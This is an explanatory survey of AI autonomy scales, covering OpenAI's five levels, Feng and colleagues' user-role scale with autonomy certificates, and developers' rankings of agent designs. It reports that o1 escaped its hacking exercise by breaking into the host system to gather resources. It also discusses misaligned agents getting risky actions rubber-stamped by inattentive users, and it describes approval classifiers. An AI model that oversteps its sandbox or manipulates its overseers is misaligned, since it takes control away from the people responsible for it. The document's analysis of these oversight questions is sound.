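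The video's presenter defended Altman's claim by arguing that, by October 2024, it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than one that the adult passes and o1 fails. People still outperformed the models on Simple Bench, a benchmark the presenter had built, but the presenter thought such tests were getting harder to make.

o1 did worse on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific research problems. Its 80 main problems are divided into 338 smaller ones, and a model has to write code for the smaller ones and combine it into a full solution. The preview version of o1 scored 7.7%. The presenter thought SciCode was a better test of level 4 than of level 2 because it is far beyond what an average person could do. But the fuller description of level 2 refers to someone with a doctorate, and SciCode is closer to the problems such a person meets at work.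 Altman's placement looks reasonable if "basic" means short questions with clear answers, but premature if it means the ordinary work of a researcher.

Two years later, the argument over level 2 is mostly of historical interest. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its newer model, that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark.

### An "AGI era" without a number

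When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, did not place the model on the scale. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Asked whether his statement was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from *The New Stack* quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

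The same month, OpenAI announced that it had met another target by building an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This resembles level 3, since some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI did not assign the system a level. Readers can only judge the company's progress on its 2024 scale by comparing the scale's wording with the evidence.

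### Agents that work for days

Astra easily meets the one-line definition of level 3. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

Working for several days on a user's behalf is a much harder requirement to meet, and OpenAI's figures from September 2026 are mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks took far less time than several days, although an agent may do more work in eight hours than a person does. The figure also excludes failed tasks.

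Altman's version of level 3 includes asking for help, so an intervention doesn't necessarily count against an agent. An agent stopping to ask its user a sensible question is very different from the user noticing that it has gone wrong and stepping in, but OpenAI's figure counts both together. OpenAI would have to report them separately, for tasks of several days, to settle whether its agents had reached level 3.

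Another problem is that an agent can work for days and produce something nobody would accept. When Astra came out, Axios cautioned that it was not yet clear how well the model could handle such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

Such errors would not disqualify an agent from level 3, because neither wording of the level mentions quality. But a manager who hears that AI has reached the "Agents" stage will probably assume the agents' work is good enough to use.

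### Innovators in mathematics

The evidence for level 4 is stronger. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model did more than aid in invention, because it produced a new result itself.

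OpenAI says Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Axios mentions an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. Such help fits "aid in invention", but it is weaker evidence for "come up with new innovations", because neither account shows how much of the central idea came from the model.

The unit distance result meets both wordings published in July 2024, so by either one OpenAI's models have reached level 4 in mathematics. But it answers a precise question that a person had already asked, and mathematicians could check the answer. The scientist Altman describes has less clearly defined work, which includes noticing oddities, deciding which questions are worth asking and recognising important findings. To meet Altman's version, an AI would have to make discoveries in a field where nobody had already written down the problem.

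### What an organisation does besides its work

Level 5 requires an AI system to run an organization as well as complete projects. A company has to decide what to make, find customers, keep its promises to them and pay its bills, and it has to continue doing so from one project to the next.

In a September 2026 post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI said that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and that they make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. High-level research planning made up a minimal share of the work its researchers handed to agents.

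Whether AI runs an organisation depends on permission as well as capability. OpenAI might keep people in charge of its priorities even if its agents could set them well. Level 5 requires only that AI be able to do the work of an organisation, so in principle a company could reach it without ever letting AI run anything, though this would be hard to prove without a trial. The clearest evidence would be an ordinary business that agents ran for a year or more, with a record of every time a person stepped in.

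OpenAI's more recent public statements do not present such a business as the goal. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that automating everything entirely was not the future they wanted, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. In *The future of the firm*, an essay that gives their own views rather than the company's, two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, imagine AI entering the organisation chart "beneath, beside, and between us". Their firm would combine people and AI, and the 2024 list has no level for a mixed organisation of that kind.

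### Did the stages arrive in order?

Altman told Y Combinator that the list was a "best guess" at the order in which things would come. The order had some logic, since an agent with a long task needs reasoning to break it into steps and notice when one fails. Altman made this link at the T-Mobile event, saying that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".

The definitions don't require this order, though. Many people who can't solve doctorate-level problems can run errands for an employer for a week, so an AI might in principle reach level 3 before level 2. A taxi firm or grocery shop can do well for decades without inventing anything, so an AI that could run one but couldn't invent would reach level 5 without reaching level 4. Innovators also need not be Agents, since someone can have an original idea and be bad at carrying it out.

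The first two stages arrived in order, with ChatGPT before o1. After that, the stages began to overlap. While testing o1 before its release, OpenAI gave the model a hacking exercise in which the target software failed to start. According to Axios, the model scanned the network, found a way into the system that hosted the exercise and got the information it needed from there. OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that o1 had gathered more resources when its original goal proved impossible. Altman placed o1 at the beginning of level 2, although it was already taking actions, which is how OpenAI describes the agents of level 3.

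Signs of level 4 also appeared early. Altman had expected the step from level 3 to level 4 to be much harder than the one before it and to need new ideas. Then Camfer, a start-up that makes engineering design software, entered a hackathon with a program built on o1. The program repeatedly revised a wing that couldn't have flown until it had a competitive amount of lift. Tan suggested this sounded like level 4. Altman replied that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively.

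After that, the order held under the one-line definitions, because AI systems could take actions well before they disproved the unit distance conjecture. It probably didn't hold under the stricter definitions. AI disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and four months later people were still intervening in most of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

A government that used the scale to plan and waited for reliable level 3 agents before preparing for level 4 would therefore have started too late.

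### Superintelligence under another name?

Some critics think the top stage goes well beyond human-level AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. One form he described is collective, in which many smaller minds together far outperform anything that exists today. An AI that did the work of a large company could come close to this and might also work much faster. On this view, OpenAI presented a path to superintelligence as a path to an ordinary colleague.

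Whether the criticism succeeds again depends on which organisation OpenAI had in mind. No single person can do the work of a car manufacturer, so an AI that could would exceed any individual, but it might only match the manufacturer without greatly exceeding it. An AI that ran a bakery would need no superhuman abilities. The criticism is weaker at level 4, because people invent things all the time.

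According to Fanatical Futurist, Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia University, thought the five steps looked more like a plan to make human workers obsolete than a roadmap to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so the two are harder to separate at OpenAI than elsewhere.

The list also leaves out AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would declare AGI at level 4, level 5 or an unannounced level 6. The Decoder equated the charter's definition of AGI with level 5. Altman's remarks at the developer conference suggest a point nearer to level 4. He expected most people would not call a level 3 system AGI, and said that speeding up scientific discovery was a very important part of having AGI. The answer mattered commercially at the time because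 OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once AGI arrived. That clause appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

Altman defended the omission of "AGI" as deliberate. In both autumn appearances, he said the term had become so "overloaded" that people meant many different things by it, and that OpenAI wanted to describe the likely steps instead. In January 2025, according to the newsletter Enlightened Spectator, he called it "a very sloppy term" and said each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people.

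Levels are useful because employees and investors could learn more in July 2024 from "We have chatbots, but not yet agents that can work for days" than from "we don't have AGI." This is a weaker argument for these particular levels, which replaced one vague term with five that each cover a shorter range and left their thresholds undefined. The change of vocabulary also didn't last, since Brockman went back to "AGI" for the launch of Astra.

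## Five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer

Feng and colleagues built their 2025 scale around the person using the AI, whereas OpenAI's stages mostly describe what the AI can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the scale as part of a project on AI and democratic freedoms. Each level is named after the user's role (DeepMind's similar names describe the AI's role). The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

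Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, whose involvement can range from direct control to light supervision. The user is whoever made the original request. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user, and remains so even if the medical agent asks it a question in return.

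The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its model, tools or surroundings.

Feng and colleagues accept that an agent's capability can influence its autonomy, and claim only that developers can also set autonomy separately. This is clearly true of lowering autonomy, since a developer can always add a question or an approval step. Raising it is harder, because although a developer can let a weak agent run unsupervised on a difficult task, the agent will probably fail.

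"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also treats agency as separate from autonomy. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised, while one with many tools can keep asking for feedback. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by reducing either its agency or its autonomy. For an email assistant, removing the ability to send messages reduces its agency, while making it ask before sending reduces its autonomy.

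### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues take one imaginary agent through all five levels to show that the level can change while everything else stays the same. The agent can operate ordinary software, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

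| Level and user's role | Who plans | Can the user take over? | When the agent asks | Controls the developer must provide | Products placed there in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | User | The user is in charge throughout | Before acting on any suggestion of its own | Planning by the user; a command or approval before each action | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
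| 2: Collaborator | User and agent | Yes, at any point | Often, about progress, problems and who does what | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
| 3: Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Not directly, but the user can pause it and request changes | When it needs expertise, preferences or missing information | Rich ways of giving feedback | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
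| 4: Approver | Agent | No provision for it | When it is stuck or needs sign-off | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions the user can set | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5: Observer | Agent | No | Never | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, despite its name, because its user is a collaborator.

At level 1 the agent leaves the planning to the user. The user decides to read some reports before looking for data, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and looks up ideas the user highlights. When the user opens a code editor to chart the data, the agent offers to complete lines of code. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and for people learning a skill.

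A level 2 agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. In a research task, for example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. They work at the same time and put their findings in a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts repeating the same searches or inventing references, the user can take over its work. This level suits tasks that an agent can't reliably finish and tasks that people want to do partly themselves.

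At level 3, the agent plans to review the literature, read a few works closely, form research questions and collect data to answer them. The user asks to see the questions before any data, so the agent removes the data collection step. Later it asks the user which areas to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can comment on the document or have the agent redo a step. An agent needs to know what its user is good at before it can ask useful questions, so it may need some training to work at its best.

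A level 4 agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. Before it starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then chooses the datasets itself, skips articles it can't open and interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password or an API key (a code that gives a program access to an online service). If the user has no key, the agent changes its analysis. Feng and colleagues think level 4 is best for work with many low-stakes decisions, though they warn that storing passwords creates a security risk.

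At level 5 the user makes the request and gets back a finished report, with charts and code. When the agent runs into a problem, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. The user can read a log of the agent's activity and stop it entirely with an off switch, but can't supply a password, correct a misunderstanding or change the question halfway through.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

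Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the user can edit the agent's work and take control. A level 2 user who dislikes a paragraph rewrites it, while a level 3 user asks the agent to rewrite it. Feng and colleagues write only that a level 3 agent "may" lack a way for the user to take over, so checking whether a product has one may not settle its level.

Read strictly, the rule also lets a developer change an agent's level without changing its behavior. If a developer added a takeover button to an agent that plans its own work and rarely asks for anything, the agent would drop to level 2 even if nobody ever pressed the button. Shneiderman had this kind of agent in mind when he argued for separate measures of automation and human control.

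OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user, shows the problem in a real product. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates it at levels 2 to 4. The user can take control and hand it back, which fits level 2, and the agent can ask for feedback, which fits level 3. In some cases the agent continues if it gets none, which the index counts as level 4. All three can happen during one task.

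A level 3 agent asks for the user's preferences, while a level 4 agent asks only for sign-off. Feng and colleagues use the format of a report as their example. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas at level 4 it chooses a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm. The user has less to think about at level 4 but is also less likely to mention something the agent hadn't considered.

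Even in this example, the levels overlap. If the user rejects the bullet points, the level 4 agent offers other formats to choose from, which is asking for a preference. The format of a report also isn't a high-risk matter or an obstacle the agent can't get past, so under a strict reading of level 4 it shouldn't ask at all. A more workable distinction would be whether the agent asks open questions, which the user can answer with something the agent didn't propose.

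Level 5 has the strictest definition, which excludes any agent that accepts even one correction from its user while it works. Feng and colleagues doubt that Level 5 agents are worth the risk in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps. They make exceptions for work so complex that a user's help would make the result worse, and for closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Both are good reasons for a user not to intervene, but they are weaker reasons for a developer to remove every means of intervening.

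*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale for public authorities and other regulated organisations, and loosens the definition of level 5. At its level 5, a supervisor monitors the agent, reviews the exceptions it flags and can intervene. On the original scale, that agent would be at level 4 or lower.

### Thirty products on the scale

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, is the largest application of the scale so far. Feng also co-wrote the scale, so the survey is limited evidence that other researchers have accepted the levels. The researchers based their ratings on public documents, product demonstrations and a few developers' replies, and did not test how the agents behave.

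They found different levels for different kinds of product:

- Chat assistants with tools are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message.
- Agents that operate a web browser are at levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, carries on by itself once it has a request, and its user can't easily steer it until it finishes.
- Platforms on which companies build their own agents are at levels 1 and 2 while an employee sets up the agent. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an event such as a new email can start it without anybody asking.

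These ranges are loose. The AI Agent Index classes both ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as chat products, yet both reach level 4. Its *Claude Code* entry gives levels 1 to 4, depending on the mode. Claude Code resembles a simple chatbot in plan mode, but can take many steps without asking when approval is automatic.

In 2025 Feng and colleagues had given each product a single level. The index gives ranges, which are more accurate but less useful to a buyer, since "levels 1 to 4" rules out only one of the five. Levels are much better suited to describing a mode or a session than a product.

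Staufer and colleagues, who included one of the scale's authors, also took level 2 to mean more autonomy than it did in the original. They admitted only agents at level 2 or above, and described level 2 agents as able to do most tasks independently while relying on a person for critical decisions. In the original table, agents that plan and do most of the work are at level 3.

The scale did help the researchers find gaps in what developers disclose. According to the AI Agent Index, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The only control that the original scale requires at level 5 is an off switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, although they run autonomously. One was HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for automating business tasks, which they rate at level 5 when changes in a company's data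 trigger it. Breeze may have an undocumented off switch.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in autonomy certificates. An autonomy certificate is a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. An independent body would issue it, possibly a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

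To get a certificate, a developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which must show that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The idea comes from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. An autonomy case would set out what the agent has to do to qualify for the level, the argument and evidence that it does so, and the conditions under which they hold. For level 3, a developer might submit records of the agent consulting its user before important choices, and explain why it would do the same on unfamiliar tasks.

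The certifier would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would receive a certificate for the level in the case. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent, the case or both. As one way to find the level, Feng and colleagues suggest assisted evaluations, which record how much help an agent needs to succeed.

It is difficult to prove that an agent will operate at no higher than its certified level of autonomy. An agent that consults its user repeatedly in tests may not do so the next time, particularly on a task unlike those tested. Software that blocks the agent until the user answers would be stronger evidence than test results, because it doesn't depend on the agent recognising that it should ask.

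A certificate would lapse whenever a change to the agent or its surroundings could alter how it interacts with its user. For instance, a new tool for editing databases might create more situations that need the user's approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might give it and its user new tasks to divide. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update could go through faster.

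Commercial agents change so often that renewing their certificates could become a serious burden. According to the AI Agent Index, the models available in ChatGPT Agent vary as OpenAI retires old ones, and each replacement would require at least a quick renewal. Responsibility is also unclear. With a product like Breeze, HubSpot supplies the platform, but its customers choose the triggers and decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither side can fully see what the other contributes. A certificate for the platform alone would provide little information about the agent that a customer builds on it.

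Certificates could be more useful where agents from different developers have to work together, because other agents could use a certificate to predict how its holder will behave. A team of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, since they would all be waiting for instructions. A team of level 5 agents might hardly communicate and would be hard to steer or debug. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or a group of level 2 agents, to work better.

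They also hope certificates would help testers decide what to examine. For an agent at level 4 or 5, testers could focus on the parts that make long-term plans. For an agent at level 2 or 3, they could focus on the parts that decide when and how to ask the user.

### When one approval is enough

Feng and colleagues use their pair of money-earning agents to criticise safety tests that record only whether an agent completes a task by itself. Such a test would flag the level 5 agent but not the level 4 agent, even if they differ only by one routine approval.

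They use the example to argue for certificates, which would let testers know that the second agent was only waiting for permission. The example is also a reason not to read a certificate as a safety rating, since a level 4 certificate sounds safer than a level 5 one but isn't in this case.

User approval at level 4 provides almost no protection against deliberate misuse, because a user who wants the agent to do something harmful will approve it. A well-meaning user can stop an agent's mistake only if they notice it. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, and worry that a misaligned agent could take advantage of a bored user to get risky actions approved.

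Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how attentive users are. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked for permission as it went. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

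Suppose an agent asks about every dangerous action and its user refuses a share *c* of them. The agent then carries out 1 − *c* of the dangerous actions it would have taken at level 5. This is 86% at the experiment's average refusal rate and 95% at the rate late in a long session. For these testers, moving from level 5 to level 4 would have prevented at most about one dangerous action in seven.

People may be more careful with their own files than the testers, who had nothing to lose in the test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product. But the failure is large, and other evidence supports the finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request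 gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but users still seem to think harder about the direction of the work, which is what a level 3 agent asks about, than about single commands. Developers may therefore get more oversight from a few questions about the plan than from hundreds of approvals.

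For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user may be tired of answering. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. A plain yes-or-no request at level 4 doesn't allow this, so if a user refuses one way of deleting a folder, the agent may propose another.

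Letting users set approval conditions in advance, as the original scale requires at level 4, may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote stopped fewer cases of the agent overstepping than approving each action or having a model review each one.

Anthropic responded by having software handle most approvals. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have used a classifier by default. This program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

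The scale has no role for this classifier. It approves actions, but it isn't the user as Feng and colleagues define the term, because it didn't make the original request. The agent would probably stay at level 4, because it still turns to a person when it gets stuck. An agent that asks its user for approval a hundred times a day would also be at level 4, even though it involves a person far more and, if the experiment is a fair guide, has less protection.

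### How to choose a level

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at ExxonMobil, praises the five roles for describing clearly what people do. It mainly criticizes the scale for providing no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what could go wrong at each level. Feng and colleagues do say what kinds of work suit each level, but a company needs more than that to make a defensible decision about a particular agent.

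The ExxonMobil team's procedure begins with the agent's capability, which sets the highest level the company may consider. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company has to redesign the application. The result depends largely on whether the agent's actions can be undone. A coding agent's changes to a project are usually reversible, but an agent's commands to a chemical plant are not. The user-role scale would put both agents at the same level if they asked for the same approvals.

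Safin and Balta add the missing information as a second scale, for agency. On this scale, an agent at level 1 can only work with the text it receives, one at level 3 can read outside sources but not change them, and one at level 5 can do things that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or submitting an official filing. They argue that the two scales are linked in practice, because an agent should be able to do less when a person is less available to catch its mistakes. An agent that scans new laws all day and posts summaries can reasonably run unsupervised because it can't change any official record.

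This is compatible with the claim that autonomy and agency are separate, because a developer can still combine any level of one with any level of the other, though some combinations are unwise. Safin and Balta also apply the levels to single steps of a job, which fits real products better than one number for the whole agent. If a developer adds a fixed pause for human review before an agent files a document, that step moves towards level 4 while the rest can stay at level 5.

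The TrustX ARC framework, which also uses the five roles, in practice counts autonomy twice. Liu and colleagues have the assessor choose an autonomy level and then score autonomy again as one of the risk dimensions. An agent that acts while a person can intervene scores 2 out of 3, and a single 2 is enough for the medium risk tier. A level 2 agent that works on its own tasks alongside its user would therefore usually be rated medium risk, even though the framework matches level 2 with low risk.

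The user-role level matters most for an agent whose user watches the log and can shut it off. Such an agent might score only 2 for autonomy, but level 5 (observer) still puts it in the top tier.

None of these procedures ensures that people have a say in the role they are given. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, observes that in scales of this kind developers set the AI's autonomy, which then determines the human's role. The person using the AI may not have chosen its level, and may not be the one who benefits from it or is responsible for the consequences. A manager might install a level 4 agent to save time and leave an employee to approve its actions all day. The scale would classify the employee as the approver even if they lacked the time to check each request or the authority to refuse it.

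## Developers' rankings of agent designs, from fixed workflows to self-directed agents

The five user roles describe an agent by what it leaves for a person to do. Software developers more often rank systems by how the program is built, particularly by how much of the control flow the language model decides. Control flow is which steps run, in what order, and when the program stops. Developers decide all of this in advance in ordinary software, but in software built around a language model they can leave some of it for the model to decide while the program runs.

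Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for its agent-building library smolagents, calls the model's influence on the control flow the system's "level of agency". This definition leaves out the system's tools, which also affect how much it can do. But developers can usually see the level in the code, and an assessor could in principle score a system by reading the code.

### One refund desk, seven designs

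Suppose an online shop gets a few hundred emails a day, many from customers who want refunds. It could automate the work in at least seven ways. In the sketches below, `model(...)` sends an instruction and some text to a language model and returns its answer.

The first design has no model. Customers fill in a form and fixed rules do the rest:

```
if days_since_delivery <= 30 and item_returned:
    pay_refund(order)
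    send(standard_yes)
else:
    send(standard_no)
```

Chase (2024), in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, puts plain code at the bottom of the six levels used at LangChain, the company he co-founded. Hugging Face's scale starts one step later, with a single call to a model:

```
decision = apply_refund_rules(order)
send(model("Explain this decision politely", email, decision))
```

The model words the reply, but the code has already decided whether the customer gets paid. Hugging Face calls this a simple processor, because the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. A chain makes several calls in a fixed order:

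```
decision = apply_refund_rules(order)
complaints = model("List the customer's complaints", email)
send(model("Answer each complaint", complaints, decision))
```

Chase gives chains a level of their own. On Hugging Face's scale this is still a simple processor, since the developer knows every step in advance. That changes with a router:

```
kind = model("Refund, fault or question?", email)
if kind == "refund": refund_steps(email)
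elif kind == "fault": repair_steps(email)
else: answer_question(email)
```

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level version of Hugging Face's scale and adds a description of who controls what. With a router, people control how each function (a named piece of the program, such as `refund_steps`) works, and the system controls when it is used.

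A tool caller gives the model a list of actions, such as looking up a parcel, offering a voucher or paying a refund:

```
tool, details = model("Choose one action", email, tools)
run(tool, details)
```

At this level, the model also fills in the details, including the amount of a refund. Mitchell and colleagues write that people still decide what the system does and the system decides how, but in their sample code the model also chooses which function to run.

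A multi-step agent repeats this in a loop and decides when to stop:

```
notes = [email]
while model("Is there more to do?", notes):
    tool, details = model("What next?", notes, tools)
    notes.append(run(tool, details))
```

If a parcel arrives late and broken, the agent can look up the order, check the courier's record, ask for a photo and refund part of the price. People control only which tools it has. Chase calls a similar design a state machine. It combines a router with a loop but still limits which actions can follow which.

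In the last design the model writes the program itself:

```
program = model("Write a program to settle this", email)
run(program)
```

This agent might discover that forty customers bought the same faulty kettle, then write a program to refund them all, even though nobody at the shop built a tool for bulk refunds. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "fully autonomous agent" and argue that nobody should develop one, because a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control.

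### Where the rankings disagree

The seven designs fit the published schemes roughly as follows. The last column uses Anthropic's division of systems into workflows and agents.

| Refund design | Hugging Face | LangChain | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Not listed | Code | Neither |
| One call | Simple processor | LLM call | A building block for both |
| Several calls in order | Simple processor | Chain | Workflow |
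| Model picks a path | Router | Router | Workflow |
| Model picks one tool | Tool call | Closest to router | Unclear |
| Model picks tools in a loop | Multi-step agent | State machine | Agent |
| Model writes and runs code | Code agent, or fully autonomous agent | Autonomous agent, if it also changes its own tools or instructions | Agent |

Hugging Face has published two versions of its scale. The smolagents documentation lists six kinds of system but rates them from zero to three stars, so a single tool call and a multi-step agent both get two. Systems in which one agent can start another get three, the same as agents that write code. The sample code for starting another agent is an ordinary "if" statement, like a router's, but more happens after the choice. In the second version, Mitchell and colleagues leave out multi-agent systems, treating them as something a developer can build from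 systems at any level, and give each of the other five kinds its own level.

LangChain's ladder has a clearer logic, which *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) sets out as three questions: who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides what steps are available. In plain code, the developer decides all three. In a single model call or a chain, the model decides the output. In a router or state machine, it also decides the next step. It decides what steps are available only in an autonomous agent. These questions give four levels, and LangChain gets six by also considering whether there is more than one call and whether there is a loop.

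Ou's example of the top level is Voyager, an agent that learned skills in Minecraft and reused them in later runs. A refund agent that wrote a new program for each email and then discarded it would be at the top of Hugging Face's scale, but it is unclear whether it would reach the top of LangChain's.

Mitchell and colleagues also say that higher levels on their scale correspond to less input from the user, as well as less code from the developer. The two often decrease together, but one can change without the other. If the shop made its multi-step agent ask a manager before every refund, the agent would be less autonomous but stay at the same level, because the model would still choose every step it proposed.

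### Anthropic's two categories

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, has no numbered levels. It calls a system a workflow if code written in advance directs the models and tools, and an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools. Willison noted that most of the guide is about workflows, for which it names five patterns. Each could help with refunds:

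- Prompt chaining breaks a job into fixed steps. One call drafts the reply and the next translates it, with a check in between if needed.
- Routing sorts the incoming emails. Anthropic's own example separates refund requests from general questions and technical support.
- Parallelization runs several calls at once. One might answer the customer while another screens the email for abuse, or three might vote on whether a photo shows real damage.
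- In orchestrator-workers, one model splits up a complicated complaint and gives the parts to others.
- In evaluator-optimizer, one model drafts a reply and another criticises it, and they repeat this until the reply is good enough.

The patterns don't form an autonomy scale because they suit different kinds of tasks. Three models voting on a photo have no more control over the program than two models working in sequence. Developers can also combine the patterns, for example by putting a vote inside one branch of a router. Anthropic presents them roughly in order of complexity, but only its distinction between workflows and agents is based on what directs the program.

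The line between workflows and agents isn't perfectly sharp. Anthropic counts an orchestrator as a workflow, although it decides the subtasks as it goes, which sounds like an agent directing its own process. Routers pose a similar problem for LangChain, which defines an agent as a system in which a model decides the control flow. LangChain's *What is an agent?* acknowledges that a simple router meets this definition but isn't what most people expect of an agent. In 2026, Ou keeps LangChain's definition and also adopts Anthropic's split, under which a router is a workflow.

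Anthropic's use of "workflow" has shifted since 2024. In its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a workflow arranges whole agents, each of which can reason and use tools within its step. The three remaining patterns are sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer. A system with a fixed order of stages and a multi-step agent at each one would therefore count as a workflow.

Claude Code has made the distinction between workflows and agents even less clear. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that since May 2026 the model has been able to write its own workflow. The model writes a script that starts many smaller agents and combines their results, and separate software runs the script. Anthropic describes the difference from ordinary agents as "who holds the plan". An ordinary agent chooses its next move turn by turn, whereas here the script contains the loops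 and branches. The script can't use the clock or random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls.

Suppose the shop has Claude write and run a script for Monday's refund emails, then reuses the script on Tuesday. On Monday the system is at the top of Hugging Face's scale, because the model wrote and ran new code. On Tuesday it is a workflow, because the code was written in advance. Both classifications are reasonable, so a useful description has to include when somebody last checked or changed the script.

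### Cost, predictability and damage

The number of model calls is a rough guide to cost. The single-call design needs one call per email, and the chain needs two. The multi-step agent described above needs two for every action and one more to decide that it has finished, so five actions take eleven calls. Chase points out that a loop could in theory make an unlimited number of calls. Developers usually set a maximum, but an agent that reaches it may leave a customer's request half-finished, and a person then has to complete it.

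Cost doesn't rise at every level, though. An agent that refunds forty kettles by writing one program may need far fewer calls than one that handles the orders in turn. Writing code can also improve results. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write code to filter what its tools returned instead of reading all of it.

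Predictability falls more steadily as designs become more self-directed. In designs up to and including the chain, the developer knows every step in advance, but not the words the model will produce. A router adds a few possible paths, and a loop adds too many to test them all. LangChain therefore advises developers to run each test several times and to check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

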